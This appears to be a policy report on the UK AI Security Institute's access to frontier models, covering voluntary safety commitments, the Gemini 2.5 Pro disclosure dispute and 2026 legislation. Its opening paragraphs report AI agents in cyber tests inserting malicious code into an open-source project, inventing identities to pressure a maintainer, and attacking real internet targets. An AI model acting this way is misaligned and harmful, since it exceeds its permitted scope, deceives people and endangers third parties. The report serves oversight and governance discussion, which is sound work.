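In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI reported that its model had put attack code on a public server, but that the setup did not work.

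AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber testing, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

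AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. The institute had also begun to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

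## The dispute over voluntary access

AISI could test the 2025 models only because their developers agreed. The leading companies had promised governments more than once to cooperate on safety testing, but people disagree about what those promises were worth. Critics want a legal duty to submit models for testing. Defenders of the voluntary system think such a duty would make companies cooperate less fully or delay the release of new models in Britain.

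### What the companies promised

The first promise dates from November 2023, when political leaders and AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at Bletchley Park for the first international AI safety summit. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), called for tests of potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. But the participants expressed only a "shared ambition" to work together. No company committed to handing over a model, and the statement set no deadline or penalty.

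Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* goes further, reporting that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It also cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given AISI this access in late April 2024. At that point, nobody could point to a published text that the companies had broken. AISI did test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release later that year, so cooperation improved without a law.

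The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a second summit, in Seoul. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is dated 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the full wording.

Under paragraph I of the commitments, companies must assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers or their home governments. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is the United States. The commitments therefore never required any of the three to give AISI a model.

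Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. A company that gave AISI no access could comply by saying so. Anthropic similarly disclosed that no government had tested Opus 4.1 or Haiku 4.5 before release.

The paragraph doesn't require companies to publish what outsiders found. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency about risk assessment, but exempts information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A developer could cite that exemption to justify leaving AISI's cyber results out of a system card, so the gaps in the 2025 cards probably don't breach the commitments.

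The companies also promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments give no outside body the power to rule that a model has crossed one.

In 2025 the British government also agreed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. These documents deal largely with public services, science and economic growth, and mention AISI in only a few lines. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February, the two sides agreed to continue Anthropic's research collaboration with AISI on capabilities and security risks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, is vaguer, stating that cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership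 with AISI and developing a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither document mentions access to models before release.

Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December, Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not require access before release, so the company could arguably satisfy the wording by sharing a model the day after launch. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a companion research agreement that covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring models' written reasoning.

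All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The ones with Anthropic and OpenAI mention existing partnerships with AISI but don't give the terms of those partnerships, such as how long AISI has access to a model or who may publish the results.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the most public dispute over the Seoul commitments. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", without a safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing report to TechCrunch, saying that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its version of a system card, when the model moved from limited release to full production. By the time of Doshi's statement, Google had opened the model to all free Gemini users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to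 TIME.

Fortune (2025) asked Google whether AISI or the US institute had evaluated the model, and reported on 9 April that the company had not addressed the question. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test.

The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after release. It was six pages long by Fortune's later count and eight by TIME's, and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The new version mentioned external testers but did not name them. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the activist group PauseAI, found no testers named in the technical reports that Google published up to June either.

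Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces a written parliamentary question about whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that AISI was talking to all major developers about their safety frameworks.

On 29 August the activist group's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians had signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) by then, and the total later reached 63. They came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google DeepMind for three things:

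- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- to name, for each release, the government agencies and other outsiders that tested the model, and when they did so.

The letter and its press coverage contain small date errors. The signatories wrote that a model card appeared "a month later", which is true of the longer version but not the first. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months before it took place.

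Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that AISI and other outside organisations were among those that checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, for safety. Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after 25 March, but gave no exact date. Someone who read only the first statement, which Nolan quotes, could easily assume that AISI had tested the model before release. Google also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

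PauseAI argues that Google violated paragraph VIII of the commitments outright and paragraph I in spirit. The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger, because Google took five months to confirm publicly that AISI had been involved, even though journalists had asked in April. But the paragraph sets no deadline, and Google did eventually answer. On paragraph I, Google said that it had tested the model itself before release, and the commitments leave outside evaluation largely to the company's judgement. Google therefore arguably kept to the text, even though hundreds of millions of people could use a model with significantly better hacking skills before AISI had confirmed access to it.

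Other companies were also late to publish safety reports. OpenAI published its report for the Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. In August, TIME noted that xAI had not yet published a report for Grok 4, which was released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had singled out Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind is based in London.

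### Arguments for and against compulsion

OpenAI's work with AISI on biological safeguards is the main evidence that trust can bring deep access. OpenAI gave AISI access to its internal systems and built custom configurations for it as the results came in. Testing the complete product was especially useful because AISI found faults in the set-up that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can go deeper and yield more than one-off pre-release tests.

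A legal minimum might not secure this kind of help. A company could meet it by giving testers a finished model for a fixed period and sending every further request to its lawyers. Its engineers would also have less reason to point testers towards weak spots if a regulator could use the findings against them.

OpenAI was comparing continuous work with one-off tests, which is a different question from whether access should be voluntary. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that regulation is unnecessary, and its example comes from biology, not cyber testing.

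A second objection to compulsion is that it could delay model releases in Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, including for cyber defence. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

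These figures are weak evidence against compulsory testing. Britain had no law requiring such tests, so the 7% must have other causes, and the EU's extra four percentage points could reflect any of its technology rules. Still, a company facing a demanding British test could launch elsewhere first, and it would lose less by delaying in Britain than in the EU because the British market is smaller.

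Critics of the voluntary system object mainly to the control it gives developers. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 did not need government tests, and Google decided when AISI would receive Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

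The government may be slower to complain publicly about late access because it wants other things from the developers. In its memorandum with OpenAI, it hoped for help with AI infrastructure, and in its memorandum with Google DeepMind, it hoped for a version of Gemini for government departments. There is no evidence that these interests influenced any of AISI's findings.

AISI, like the developers, chooses what to release, and in 2025 it published no cyber evaluation of an individual named model. A legal right of access would not change that unless the law also required publication.

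Even guaranteed access before release could come too late for some risks. The research nonprofit METR remarked in the GPT-5 system card that risks from a company's internal use of a model arise before outside testers get access to it. Staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments, and someone could steal it. A law that tied testing to public release would miss this period. Testers would need access during development to cover it, which is the kind of continuing relationship that OpenAI recommends. But companies can refuse this earlier access too while access remains voluntary.

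GPT-5.5 illustrates the complaint that AISI's findings do not bind developers. In 2026, AISI found a serious weakness in the model's cyber safeguards and could not confirm that OpenAI's final fix worked. The fix may well have been sound, but OpenAI had no legal duty to wait until AISI could check it, and the public had to rely on the company's own assurance.

Both sides can cite this case. AISI found the weakness through voluntary cooperation, and OpenAI responded to it. A right of access would not have helped much, since AISI already had access. AISI would have needed a power to delay the release, or at least a right to retest the final version, and Parliament could create a right of access without granting either.

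Developers would also have reason to ask for security guarantees in return, because models in AISI's tests attacked real targets on the internet in July 2026.

### Where the law stands

In mid-November 2026 AISI still had no legal right of access to any model. The Labour Party had raised expectations of such a right before it won the 2024 election. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said during the campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. According to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation by February 2025 to align more closely with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The committee found in November 2026 that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

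The government announced a package of measures on 12 October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents. The Cabinet Office said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with AI risks. They would look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses, and prepare for emergencies caused by AI agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and urged developers not to release systems they could not adequately control. The measures did not include a right for AISI to test models.

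A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a measure to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

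As Smith reads it, the clause would be the closest Britain has come to compulsory testing. It would not give AISI a right to examine every frontier model before release. The government would hold the powers, and they would apparently apply to a developer when an essential service relied on its model, which usually happens after release. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow, so much of the detail is not yet settled. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such wide powers, because the government introduced them at the last substantive stage for amendments. The committee's report, approved three weeks after the amendment appeared, still listed the lack of statutory access to models among its ten gaps.

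The European Union already has compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain is outside the EU, so these powers do not directly help AISI.

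The EU's rules may not cover every risky stage of development either. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' own testing of models outside the law. If they are right, the rules do not cover part of the pre-release period that METR was worried about.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues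 that the result is licensing in practice. American officials can therefore pressure a developer that refuses to cooperate, which AISI cannot do.

The American framework gives the US government access but gives AISI no rights. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". American officials may therefore have some influence over what AISI can test, but the announcement did not explain their role.
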